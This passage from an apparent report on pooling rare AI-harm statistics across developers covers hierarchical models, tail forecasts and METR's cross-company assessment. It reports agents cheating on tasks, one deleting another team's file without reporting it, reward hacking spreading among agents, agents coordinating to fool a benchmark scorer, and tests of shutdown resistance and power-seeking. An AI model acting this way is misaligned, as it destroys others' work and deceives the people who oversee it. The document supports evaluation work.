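Here ℓ₁ is the lead site's log-likelihood per patient, g₁ and h₁ are its slope and curvature at β̄, and g and h are the averages over all sites. The correction terms make the curve's slope and curvature at β̄ match these averages. The rest of its shape, including the skew, comes from the lead site.

Duan, Luo and colleagues (2020) tested such a method for Cox regression in *Learning from local to global*. In their simulations, its estimates stayed within 0.1% of those from the merged analysis. Ordinary meta-analysis was substantially biased when fewer than 5% of patients had the event, and its bias reached 20% when only 1% did. Even events at that 1% rate are far more common than the harms in the five-developer example.

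The method relies on the lead site being typical. Edmondson, Luo and colleagues (2021), who adapted it to counts with many zeros in *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm*, assume that data at different sites have the same distribution. Differences between sites cause no trouble when estimating only an event rate. In the five-developer example, the log-likelihoods differ only in slope, so the surrogate is exact whichever developer leads. But in a regression, the likelihood for a lead developer whose users mostly write code might have quite a different shape from the likelihood for one whose users mostly chat.

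Yong Chen, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote the grid study and all the studies here that propose derivative or surrogate methods. The results agree with the mathematics, but they would be more convincing if other groups tested the methods on very rare events.

AI developers may also dislike the lead site's role. The lead site needs its own transcripts, which an outside coordinator doesn't have, so one developer would have to lead and would receive its rivals' slopes and curvatures. Tong and colleagues suggest that every site could take a turn as lead and that the network could then average the results. This would be fairer, but every developer would see all the others' summaries. With a grid, the developers can send their curves to a neutral coordinator instead.

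## When the true rates differ: cheating rates across AI models

Five developers can use a grid of log-likelihoods to reproduce the merged analysis almost perfectly. This is useful only if the merged analysis is appropriate, and one that assumes every model has the same rate may not be. Recent tests of how often AI agents cheat show that the true rates can differ widely between models.

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

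| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates can differ between models by a factor of almost 80 on the same test, and by a factor of eight within one company. Cheating is not a rare event here, so these figures don't help with estimating tiny rates.

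The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have had 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. Since 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, some scenarios must have had more than one variant. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. That is too wide to rank the best models, but chance cannot explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

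### Three targets

If five of these models (Astra, Fable 5.2, Neon, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each had 125 independent runs, a merged analysis that assumed a common rate would estimate it at 25.3%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 29%. None of the five models has a rate inside that interval, and more runs would only make it narrower.

The 25.3% is still correct as the average cheating rate across these five models. A regulator might care more about the average weighted by use. If Astra handled 80% of all tasks and the others 5% each, that average would be 6.9%. A company about to release a new model would want to know that model's likely rate. The 25.3% is a poor guide to it, because three of the five models are at 8% or below and two are above 50%.

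The common-rate estimate weights each model by its number of test runs, so it may differ even from the plain average of the models' rates. If Astra had ten times as many runs as each of the others, the pooled rate would fall from 25.3% to 9.6% without any model changing. A coordinator should therefore decide which quantity to estimate before choosing a method.

### Fitting a hierarchical model from the curves

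A hierarchical model can estimate all three targets. It treats developer i's event rate, θᵢ, as a draw from a shared distribution with average m and relative spread s, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If s = 0, every developer has the same rate, and if s = 1, the rates typically differ from m by about as much as m itself.

Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses*, give the standard formula for fitting such a model. In the notation used here, it is

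p(m, s | D₁, …, D₅) ∝ p(m, s) × I₁ × … × I₅

where Iᵢ = ∫ p(Dᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ | m, s) dθᵢ

The developer's data enter only through p(Dᵢ | θᵢ), which is the likelihood curve that the drug-safety networks already send. The coordinator can do the rest alone:

1. Pick a pair of values for m and s.
2. For each developer, multiply the likelihood curve by the distribution of rates that m and s imply, and find the area under the result. This is Iᵢ, the probability of that developer's results for those values.
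3. Multiply the five areas together, then multiply by the prior for m and s.
4. Repeat for other values of m and s.

If a developer's curve is correct only up to a constant factor, that factor multiplies every result equally and cancels. The result is exactly what a hierarchical analysis of the merged data would give, so developers don't need to share their transcripts for this analysis, even when their rates differ. The calculation also gives an updated posterior for each developer and a prediction for a new model.

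The grid must also reach lower when rates differ. If the average were 5 per 100,000 and s were 2, about 29% of developers would have rates below 0.1 per 100,000, where the earlier grid stopped. The coordinator can treat the curve from a developer with no events as flat below that point.

Blomstedt and colleagues also propose using each site's posterior in place of its likelihood, so that the local experts' prior knowledge carries over. This makes sense when the prior contains real knowledge, but it can fail badly with a default prior. If a developer observed no events, its posterior under the Jeffreys prior rises without limit as the rate approaches zero, and the formula would then give infinite support to every spread above about 1.4. The coordinator should divide out default priors before applying the formula.

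Means and standard errors are not a safe substitute for the curves either. Maronge (2026), in *Federated Learning with shrinkr*, demonstrates software that fits hierarchical models from either kind of summary, but warns that means and standard errors work only when the local posteriors are close to normal. The usual formula for between-study variance uses Q, the sum of squared differences from the weighted average, each divided by its variance. With five studies, any Q up to 4 is attributed to chance. In the five-developer example, Q is 3.2 when calculated from the means and standard deviations of the local posteriors under the uniform prior, so the estimated variation between developers would be zero.

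### How far the five developers differ

Under a common rate, the chance that one developer has at least four of the five events, given earlier as about 3%, is

5 × (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵) = 3.4%

However, a coordinator that tracked ten separate harms would see at least one result this lopsided about 29% of the time. The check also often misses large differences. If one developer's model were four times as risky as each of the others, the five events would be this lopsided only about 19% of the time. An even split would therefore be weak evidence that the rates are equal.

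The hierarchical model uses the same evidence to estimate s. Suppose the rates follow a Gamma distribution, and give the logarithm of m a flat prior. Then the results are more probable under a spread of s than under a common rate by a factor of

625(1 + s²)(1 + 2s²)(1 + 3s²) ÷ [(5 + s²)(5 + 2s²)(5 + 3s²)(5 + 4s²)]

The factor is 1 when s = 0, about 5 when s = 1, and peaks at 8.8 when s is slightly above 2. Any spread s between about 0.9 and 5 gives at least half that maximum. Five events among five developers are therefore some evidence that the true rates differ, but they barely constrain by how much.

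For a given s, a developer with x events has an estimated rate, per 100,000 runs, of

5 × (1 + s²x) ÷ (1 + s²)

This estimate is a weighted average of the raw merged rate of 5 and the developer's own raw rate of 5x, where x is its number of events. With s = 1, the two rates get equal weight, so the estimate is 12.5 for the developer with four events and 2.5 for each developer with none. With s = 2, the estimates are 17 and 1.

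The data leave s so uncertain that its prior has a large effect on the answer. The table compares a common rate with four priors. A *half-normal* prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, so a small scale means the analyst expects small differences. For the average weighted by use, the developer with four events has 60% of use and the others have 10% each.

| Prior for s | Each zero-event developer | Developer with four events | Average weighted by use | Chance that a new model has four or more events in 20,000 runs |
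|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (common rate) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.25 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 11% |
| Even over log s², from −10 to 10 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 12% |
| Even over s, from 0 to 100 | 0.6 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 16% |

*The first three columns of results are posterior means per 100,000 runs.*

From the second row to the last, the estimate for the developer with four events triples and the chance that a new model does equally badly quadruples, even though the data are the same.

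The table omits the plain average of the five models' rates because its posterior is the same under all of these priors as under the common-rate model, with a mean of 5.0 per 100,000 and a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.2. (The earlier target of 6.0 used a uniform prior for the rate.) So when all the tests are the same size, the common-rate analysis gives a sound estimate of the average over the models tested. It is a mistake to treat that average as the rate of a particular model, or of the next one.

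### Choosing a prior for the spread

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine a few small trials of a treatment for a rare disease. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* (Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes, 2020) uses simulated sets of two, four or six trials to compare 12 priors for τ, the standard deviation of the treatment effect between trials. The effect was a log odds ratio, so τ differs from s, though the two are similar when differences are small.

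They recommend a prior that is uniform on log τ² from −10 to 10, which favours small values of τ but allows very large ones. They advise against the half-normal prior with scale 1, although other researchers have suggested it for rare diseases. With that prior, the 95% intervals were too wide when the trials were similar and too narrow when they differed a lot. Priors that favoured large differences led to overestimates of the treatment effect.

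The choice of prior for τ also mattered in real data. Three trials tested an antibody treatment for multifocal motor neuropathy, a muscle-weakening disease, in a total of 36 patients. Depending on the prior, the estimated odds ratio for improvement ranged from about 10 to 26. The probability that the treatment worked was 97% under the half-normal prior and 93% under the recommended prior.

The recommendation is a reasonable starting point for AI developers, but it only loosely fits their case, because Pateras and colleagues studied comparisons between two groups with event rates of at least 5% in the control group. Their choice of −10 as the limit also affects the estimates. In the five-developer example, extending it to −20 would put more prior probability on nearly equal rates and lower the estimate for the developer with four events from 14.0 to 12.3.

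The choice of statistical model can matter as much as the choice of prior. *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis* (Holling, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) analyzes eight studies of self-help books for young people with depression or anxiety. Two had no dropouts in either group. A standard meta-analysis drops such studies, while models of the raw counts can keep them.

| Method | Variance between studies (95% interval) | Risk ratio for dropping out (95% interval) |
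|---|---|---|
| Count model, separate baseline for each study | 0.00 (0 to 0.43) | 1.84 (1.22 to 2.77) |
| Count model, baselines from a shared distribution | 0.07 (0 to 1.10) | 1.73 (1.00 to 3.00) |
| Standard meta-analysis | 0.19 (0 to 3.16) | 1.66 (0.93 to 2.95) |

The first row shows a clear increase in dropouts among the young people given books, but the last row does not. All three intervals for the variance include zero, so eight studies were not enough to show whether the effect varied.

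Estimating the spread was no easier with six hospitals in Maronge's demonstration, which used simulated data. The true spread of an age effect between hospitals was 0.015, but the model estimated 0.006, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.020. As with the five developers, the estimated spread was less stable than the estimated average. Doubling the scale of the prior raised the spread estimate to 0.009, while the average effect stayed at about 0.05.

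Maronge also suggests that the coordinator flag any site whose estimate is many median absolute deviations from the median. This rule would work badly for rare events. When three of five developers have no events, the median absolute deviation is zero, so the rule would flag every developer that found an event.

Harms that are common enough to measure may be a better source of information about s. The five cheating rates used earlier have a spread of about 1.15, and fixing s at that value would give an estimate of 13.6 per 100,000 for the developer with four events. But those five models are a biased sample because they were chosen to show a wide range, so a coordinator should use all 20. The spread may also differ between harms. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, although they cheated more than those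 from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences in definition can also add to the apparent spread. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that published audits of cybersecurity tasks found cheating in anywhere from 0.3% of logs to 37.1% of successful runs.

With so few developers, the coordinator should publish results under several priors, including the recommended one. If a decision depends on the choice of prior, there is not yet enough data to settle it.

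Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single rate for Google would be misleading, as would a single rate for the industry. But the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so knowing the developer helps predict a model's rate. A three-level statistical model can account for both by letting AI models vary around their developer's average and developers vary around an overall average. Each developer would then send a separate curve for every AI model.

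### When the tests overlap

Overlapping tests break the independence that multiplying likelihoods requires, so the product counts some of the evidence more than once.

Suppose all five developers use the same 20,000 prompts, and the prompt alone determines whether the event occurs. If the first test is clean, the other four will be too, so they add no information. The correct 95% upper bound is 15 per 100,000, but multiplying the five curves gives 3 per 100,000. An analyst with all the transcripts could spot the repeated prompts and allow for them, but a coordinator with only the curves could not. Overlapping prompts are therefore a stronger reason than differing rates to want more than the curves.

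Shared prompts are useful for comparing models. Gray Swan gives every model the same 25 scenarios, so an unusually tempting scenario affects them all. But testing more models on those scenarios does little to show how often agents cheat on other tasks.

When developers share a grader, its errors do not average out. If all five developers use a grader that catches somewhere between 40% and 80% of events, a recorded rate of 5 per 100,000 corresponds to a true rate between 6.3 and 12.5 per 100,000. Adding more developers with the same grader does not narrow that range. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating. It instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This removes the grader's error for those loopholes, but not for cheats that nobody anticipated.

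If one developer trains its model on another's outputs, the two models may share weaknesses. Runs of each model still provide evidence about that model's own rate, but the hierarchical formula would treat the two rates as independent draws from the shared distribution. It would then understate how much rates vary across developers and give too narrow a range for the rate of an unrelated new model.

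Agents can influence one another during a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Faisal describes a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool a benchmark's scorer. Treating each of those agents as an independent run could turn one episode into more than a thousand events.

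### Averaging power posteriors

A simple correction for overlap uses the correlation between the developers' estimates. If J equally precise estimates each have variance V, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

V × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] ÷ J

With five developers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.6V instead of 0.2V. The five tests are worth only about 1.7 independent ones.

The coordinator can allow for this with a *power posterior*, which raises the likelihood to some power before combining it with the prior. The effect is similar to multiplying the numbers of runs and events by that power. Here the power would be 1/3, so 5 events in 100,000 runs would count as 1.67 events in 33,333. Under a uniform prior, the merged mean would rise from 6.0 to 8.0 per 100,000, because the prior would have more weight. The 95% interval would widen from 2.2–11.7 to about 1.4–20.

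*Bayesian Model Averaging-inspired Evidence Synthesis in Federated Healthcare Studies*, a 2025 proposal by Chattopadhyay, Schuemie and Suchard from the drug-safety network OHDSI, uses power posteriors differently. It chooses the power so that each local posterior has about the same variance as a posterior from all the data. For five developers with equal numbers of tests, the power would be 5, as if each had run 100,000 tests. The coordinator then takes a weighted average of the five curves instead of multiplying them. Averaging protects against overlap because the average of two identical curves is the same curve, while their product is narrower.

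If the coordinator can estimate how the local results are correlated, it chooses the weights that minimize the variance of the combined mean, which reduces the influence of analyses that largely repeat others. Otherwise, it gives more weight to analyses whose posteriors moved further from the prior.

In the five-developer example, with uniform priors and equal weights, the sharpened curves have means of 1, 1, 1, 6 and 21 per 100,000. Their average is 6.0, the same as in the merged analysis, but the combined curve has separate peaks and gives an 18% chance of a rate above 15 per 100,000, compared with 0.28% in the merged analysis. It is closer to a description of how the developers differ than to a posterior for their average. Weights based on information would also favour the zero-event developers, whose posteriors are the narrowest. Making the weights proportional to the information gained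 would lower the mean to 5.4, which is a mild form of the problem with inverse-variance weights.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that in simulations, their estimates were about as accurate as those from the full data, and their intervals were better calibrated than those from a rival averaging method. They also combined 15 versions of one vaccine-safety analysis, all run on the same database. The outcome was a bruised toenail, which vaccines should not affect. Their posterior included the true effect of zero, while the rival's did not. This is only one outcome, and a wider posterior is more likely to include the true effect.

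The main obstacle for AI developers is that the curves alone do not show how much their prompts overlap. Developers could help by sending one curve for shared prompts and another for private ones. Suppose each of the five ran 10,000 prompts of each kind and saw no events. The private tests would add up to 50,000 separate runs. The shared tests would count as anywhere from 10,000 separate runs, if the prompt alone determines the outcome, to 50,000, if the prompt makes no difference. The combined 95% upper bound would then lie between 3 and 5 events per 100,000 runs, and the coordinator could report that range without seeing any transcripts.

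## Estimates of rare behaviour that are not simple counts

Repeated prompts can mislead a coordinator even when only one developer uses them. Suppose a developer samples 200 prompts 100 times each and sees no events in 20,000 runs. If 1 prompt in 100 produces the event a tenth of the time and the rest never do, the true event rate is 100 per 100,000. The chance that none of the 200 prompts can produce the event is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15 per 100,000, nearly seven times lower than the true rate.

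With 20,000 different prompts run once each, the chance of seeing no events would be about 2 in a billion. Williams and colleagues largely avoid the problem by generating one new response per conversation. But repeating a prompt also shows how likely it is to cause the event, and newer methods use this to estimate rates too low to measure by counting.

### What repeated runs are worth

The earlier formula for correlated developers also applies to repeated runs of one prompt. If the correlation between runs is ρ, then m runs are worth

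m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. In the example, ρ is about 0.1, so 100 runs of a prompt are worth about 9, and the whole test is worth about 1,850. More repeats barely help, because the value per prompt can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 10. Repeated grading has the same limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

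*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard correction for grouped questions, which widens the error bar when results in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average. If a test finds no instances of the behaviour, every result equals the average, so the corrected error bar is still zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each prompt has its own event probability drawn from a Beta distribution. Kaur prefers this to putting the effective number of runs into an exact binomial formula. The choice makes a large difference to the clean test above.

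| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20,000 independent runs | 15 |
| Beta-binomial model with the correct ρ | 65 |
| Bad prompts produce the event a tenth of the time | 149 |
| 1,850 effective runs | 162 |
| The prompt alone determines the outcome | 1,490 |

*Bounds per 100,000 runs. The true rate is 100.*

Even with the correct ρ, the beta-binomial bound is below the true rate. A Beta distribution with that correlation spreads the risk over more prompts, so about 2.3% of prompts would show an event within 100 runs, compared with 1% in the example. The beta-binomial model therefore gives a clean test too low a probability. The test can't show which assumption is right, because a result with no events contains no information about ρ. The developer could estimate ρ from a similar but more common behaviour, or report the bound of 1,490.

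Developers also need to say what they counted. Kaur describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.22%.

A better summary would list how many prompts produced no events, how many produced one, and so on, along with the number of runs per prompt. If the prompts are independent draws from the same source, this table contains everything a merged analysis needs to estimate the event rate, and it reveals no prompt text.

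The table could also change the conclusion about differences between developers. In the five-developer example, the evidence for different rates comes from one developer's four events. If all four came from one prompt, there would be only two bad prompts, one at each of two developers, and no evidence that the rates differ.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues can make a forecast even from a test with no events. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. A model might refuse a prompt 999 times in 1,000, so one run would probably make the prompt look safe. The forecast uses the prompts that came closest to causing the event:

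1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Rank the scores. The tenth-highest score among 1,000 prompts, for instance, marks roughly the riskiest 1%.
4. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

   log S(ψ) = b − αψ

5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back to a probability. This forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

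The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* type, for which log S is nearly straight in the tail.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000 prompts. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Extending the line repeats that reduction for each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast highest probability is about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts, 1 in 60 among 100,000 and 1 in 15 among a million.

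Jones and colleagues made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts. They checked forecasts of the highest elicitation probability against sets of up to 90,000 prompts. To check forecasts of the chance of at least one event, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same pool of prompts. To study harmful instructions, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They also wrote about 100,000 system prompts, which set an assistant's role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the riskiest.

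| Forecast | Behaviour | Tail line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | Harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one event | Harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability | Misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | Misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

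*Average errors in powers of ten, so 1 means a tenfold error.*

The tail line was clearly better than the baseline, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. About 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Its forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so they tended to err on the cautious side.

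Most of the tests on harmful instructions measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In this test, the average error in the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17. When that probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the change 75% of the time.

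### When the test lacks the worst kind of prompt

The forecasts did worse on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a response to a user prompt marked as toxic in the WildChat collection began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Their analysis explains why the forecast can be too high or too low. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the fitted line fall too slowly as the score rises, which raises the forecast. Curvature in the true tail can raise or lower it. A rare kind of prompt missing from the test lowers it, and developers can't detect this gap from the test scores. Jones and colleagues generated their harmful-instruction prompts from a few templates, so they were less likely to have this problem than a developer with real users.

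Pooling could help by making rare kinds of prompt less likely to be missed. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of being absent from one developer's 1,000 test prompts, but only a 61% chance of being absent from the combined 5,000 prompts of five such developers. If it appears in only one developer's tests, the coordinator must combine the tail estimates without averaging away its effect.

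Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail follows the line. In a game where models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. Models trained this way would probably have differently shaped tails from other models, which is another reason not to assume a common tail across developers.

### Estimating the risk of one prompt

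Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling* to reduce the compute needed. The method samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's probability of a harmful answer.

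Five small open-weight models were tested on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, but the comparison runs of 10,000 samples were far too small to check those. The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models but a coordinator would not have.

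Even a precise estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about the event rate. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests were good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%. However, the random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides, which would make this easier than predicting new requests.

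A developer that uses importance sampling must also send information about its weights. Suppose 500 samples include 50 harmful answers, with weights w that add up to 0.05. The estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. A coordinator who saw only "50 harmful answers in 500 samples" would put it at 10%. The precision depends on how evenly the weight is spread, and a rough measure of the number of events the sample is worth is

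(sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

where both sums cover only the harmful answers. If one answer has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the 50 answers are worth only about four events, as if the developer had seen four in 40,000 ordinary runs.

For each prompt, the developer should therefore send the number of samples and both sums. The coordinator also needs to know how the developer chose the prompts, because the variation between prompts may be much larger than the error on any one prompt. Even then, the sums can look reassuring if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harm that the original does.

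### Sending a tail

A developer that fits a tail line could send α and b, and the coordinator could convert them to an event rate. On the line, the share of prompts with −log p below L is e^b × L^α. Averaging p over these prompts gives

θ = e^b × Γ(1 + α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the earlier example, α is about 5.7 and b about −19.5, so the event rate is about 0.13 per 100,000. A clean test of 1,000 prompts, run once each, would only give an upper bound of 300 per 100,000. The line seems to offer far more information, but about nine-tenths of the estimated rate comes from prompts riskier than the top 1 in 1,000. The test would hardly have sampled any of these.

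The developer must send the joint uncertainty in α and b. With ten scores above the threshold, the standard error of α is about a third of its value. A steeper line also has a lower b, so the two errors largely cancel, and the event rate is uncertain by a factor of roughly four. A coordinator who received separate error bars and treated them as independent would calculate an uncertainty factor of about 300.

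Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work, but a short summary from the developer would be enough to calculate them. If the tail is straight above an agreed score u and the elicitation probabilities are accurate, the developer needs to send only three numbers: how many prompts it tested, how many scored above u, and by how much those exceeded u on average. The coordinator can rebuild the joint likelihood of α and b from these. Noisy elicitation probabilities would require a fuller analysis, and the developer could send its results as a grid of likelihoods over α and b.

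### Why averaging tails fails

The average excess also estimates 1/α, which statisticians call the *tail index* of 1/(−log p). A larger index means a heavier tail, so the risk grows faster as the number of prompts increases. *Distributed Inference for Tail Risk* (2021) proves that the average of separately estimated tail indices approaches the estimate from the merged samples when all the samples come from the same distribution. This result is not guaranteed to hold across AI developers, because their samples may come from different distributions.

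Suppose five developers handle equal traffic, and the riskiest prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ at each. Each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a fifth at four of the developers (α = 10.3) and by half at the fifth (α = 3.3).

At the fifth developer, 1 prompt in 100,000 would then produce the event at least a tenth of the time, compared with fewer than 1 in a billion at each of the others. Across all traffic, about 2 prompts in a million would do so, almost all from the fifth developer. Using the average α of 8.9 instead gives about 4 in a billion, which is 470 times too low. The averaged line underestimates the event rate by a smaller factor, 2.4.

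The coordinator should average the shares of prompts instead of the parameters:

S(ψ) = w₁S₁(ψ) + … + w₅S₅(ψ)

Here Sᵢ is developer i's tail and wᵢ is its share of traffic. Even if the fifth developer handled only 1% of traffic, it would account for over 99% of these high-risk prompts. To include the uncertainty, the coordinator can draw α and b from each developer's joint posterior, calculate the weighted sum, and repeat this many times.

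Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, recommend testing whether tail indices are equal before pooling them, unless there is strong reason to believe they are. Their test compares each estimate with a weighted average of them all, but it could easily miss the difference in this example. If each developer used ten scores and estimated its own index perfectly, the test statistic would be 4.5, below the 9.5 needed to reject equality at the 5% level. Each developer would need about 22 scores to reach 9.5. The statistic is low partly because the weights favour precise estimates and give the heaviest tail only 2.5% of the total. Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify averaging the tails.

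The weighted sum also assumes that each tail describes that developer's real traffic. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often 12 models produced extremely long answers and how often ten of them repeated themselves. Their method generates artificial prompts and gradually concentrates on those causing the worst behaviour, while tracking how rare those prompts are. The results varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. Artificial prompts can help compare models, but a coordinator should not weight the resulting tails by traffic.

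## METR's assessment of four developers: who takes part and what counts as an event

Every method of pooling depends on developers submitting their results and using the same definition of an event, and neither is easy to arrange. AI developers came closest in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the same outside evaluator access to their internal models. METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

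METR sorted its evidence into what agents could do, whether they might try it and whether they would succeed, so it was not trying to pool event rates. But a coordinator who wanted to pool them would need similar agreements from the same companies, and the terms those companies accepted from METR are a good guide to what the coordinator could expect.

### From questionnaire to public report

The process had four stages:

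1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also answered questions about what the models could do and how its staff used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. The companies had no right to approve it, though METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

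Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process, describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Every question needed an obvious link to the risk under study, so METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss all the information.

A request for the number of events and runs would easily pass this filter, but a coordinator also needs answers to vaguer questions. For example, the coordinator would have to ask how the developer built its test to learn that 20,000 runs were 200 prompts repeated 100 times each.

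METR also let companies redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. It noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it did this because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

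These compromises seem tolerable in a report that rests on many kinds of evidence. They would distort a count more, because removing one event out of five lowers the raw rate by a fifth. A pooling agreement should therefore let developers redact the description of an event but still require them to count it.

Later agreements vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began getting nearly the same access as an employee in October 2026.

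METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that greater access can lead to redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. This time, METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes similar terms between OpenAI and another evaluator, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

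The usual commercial reason for redaction hardly applies to pooling, because a likelihood curve for one kind of failure contains nothing about how a company trains its models. Companies still have a reason to redact results that would embarrass them.

### A developer that leaves unseen

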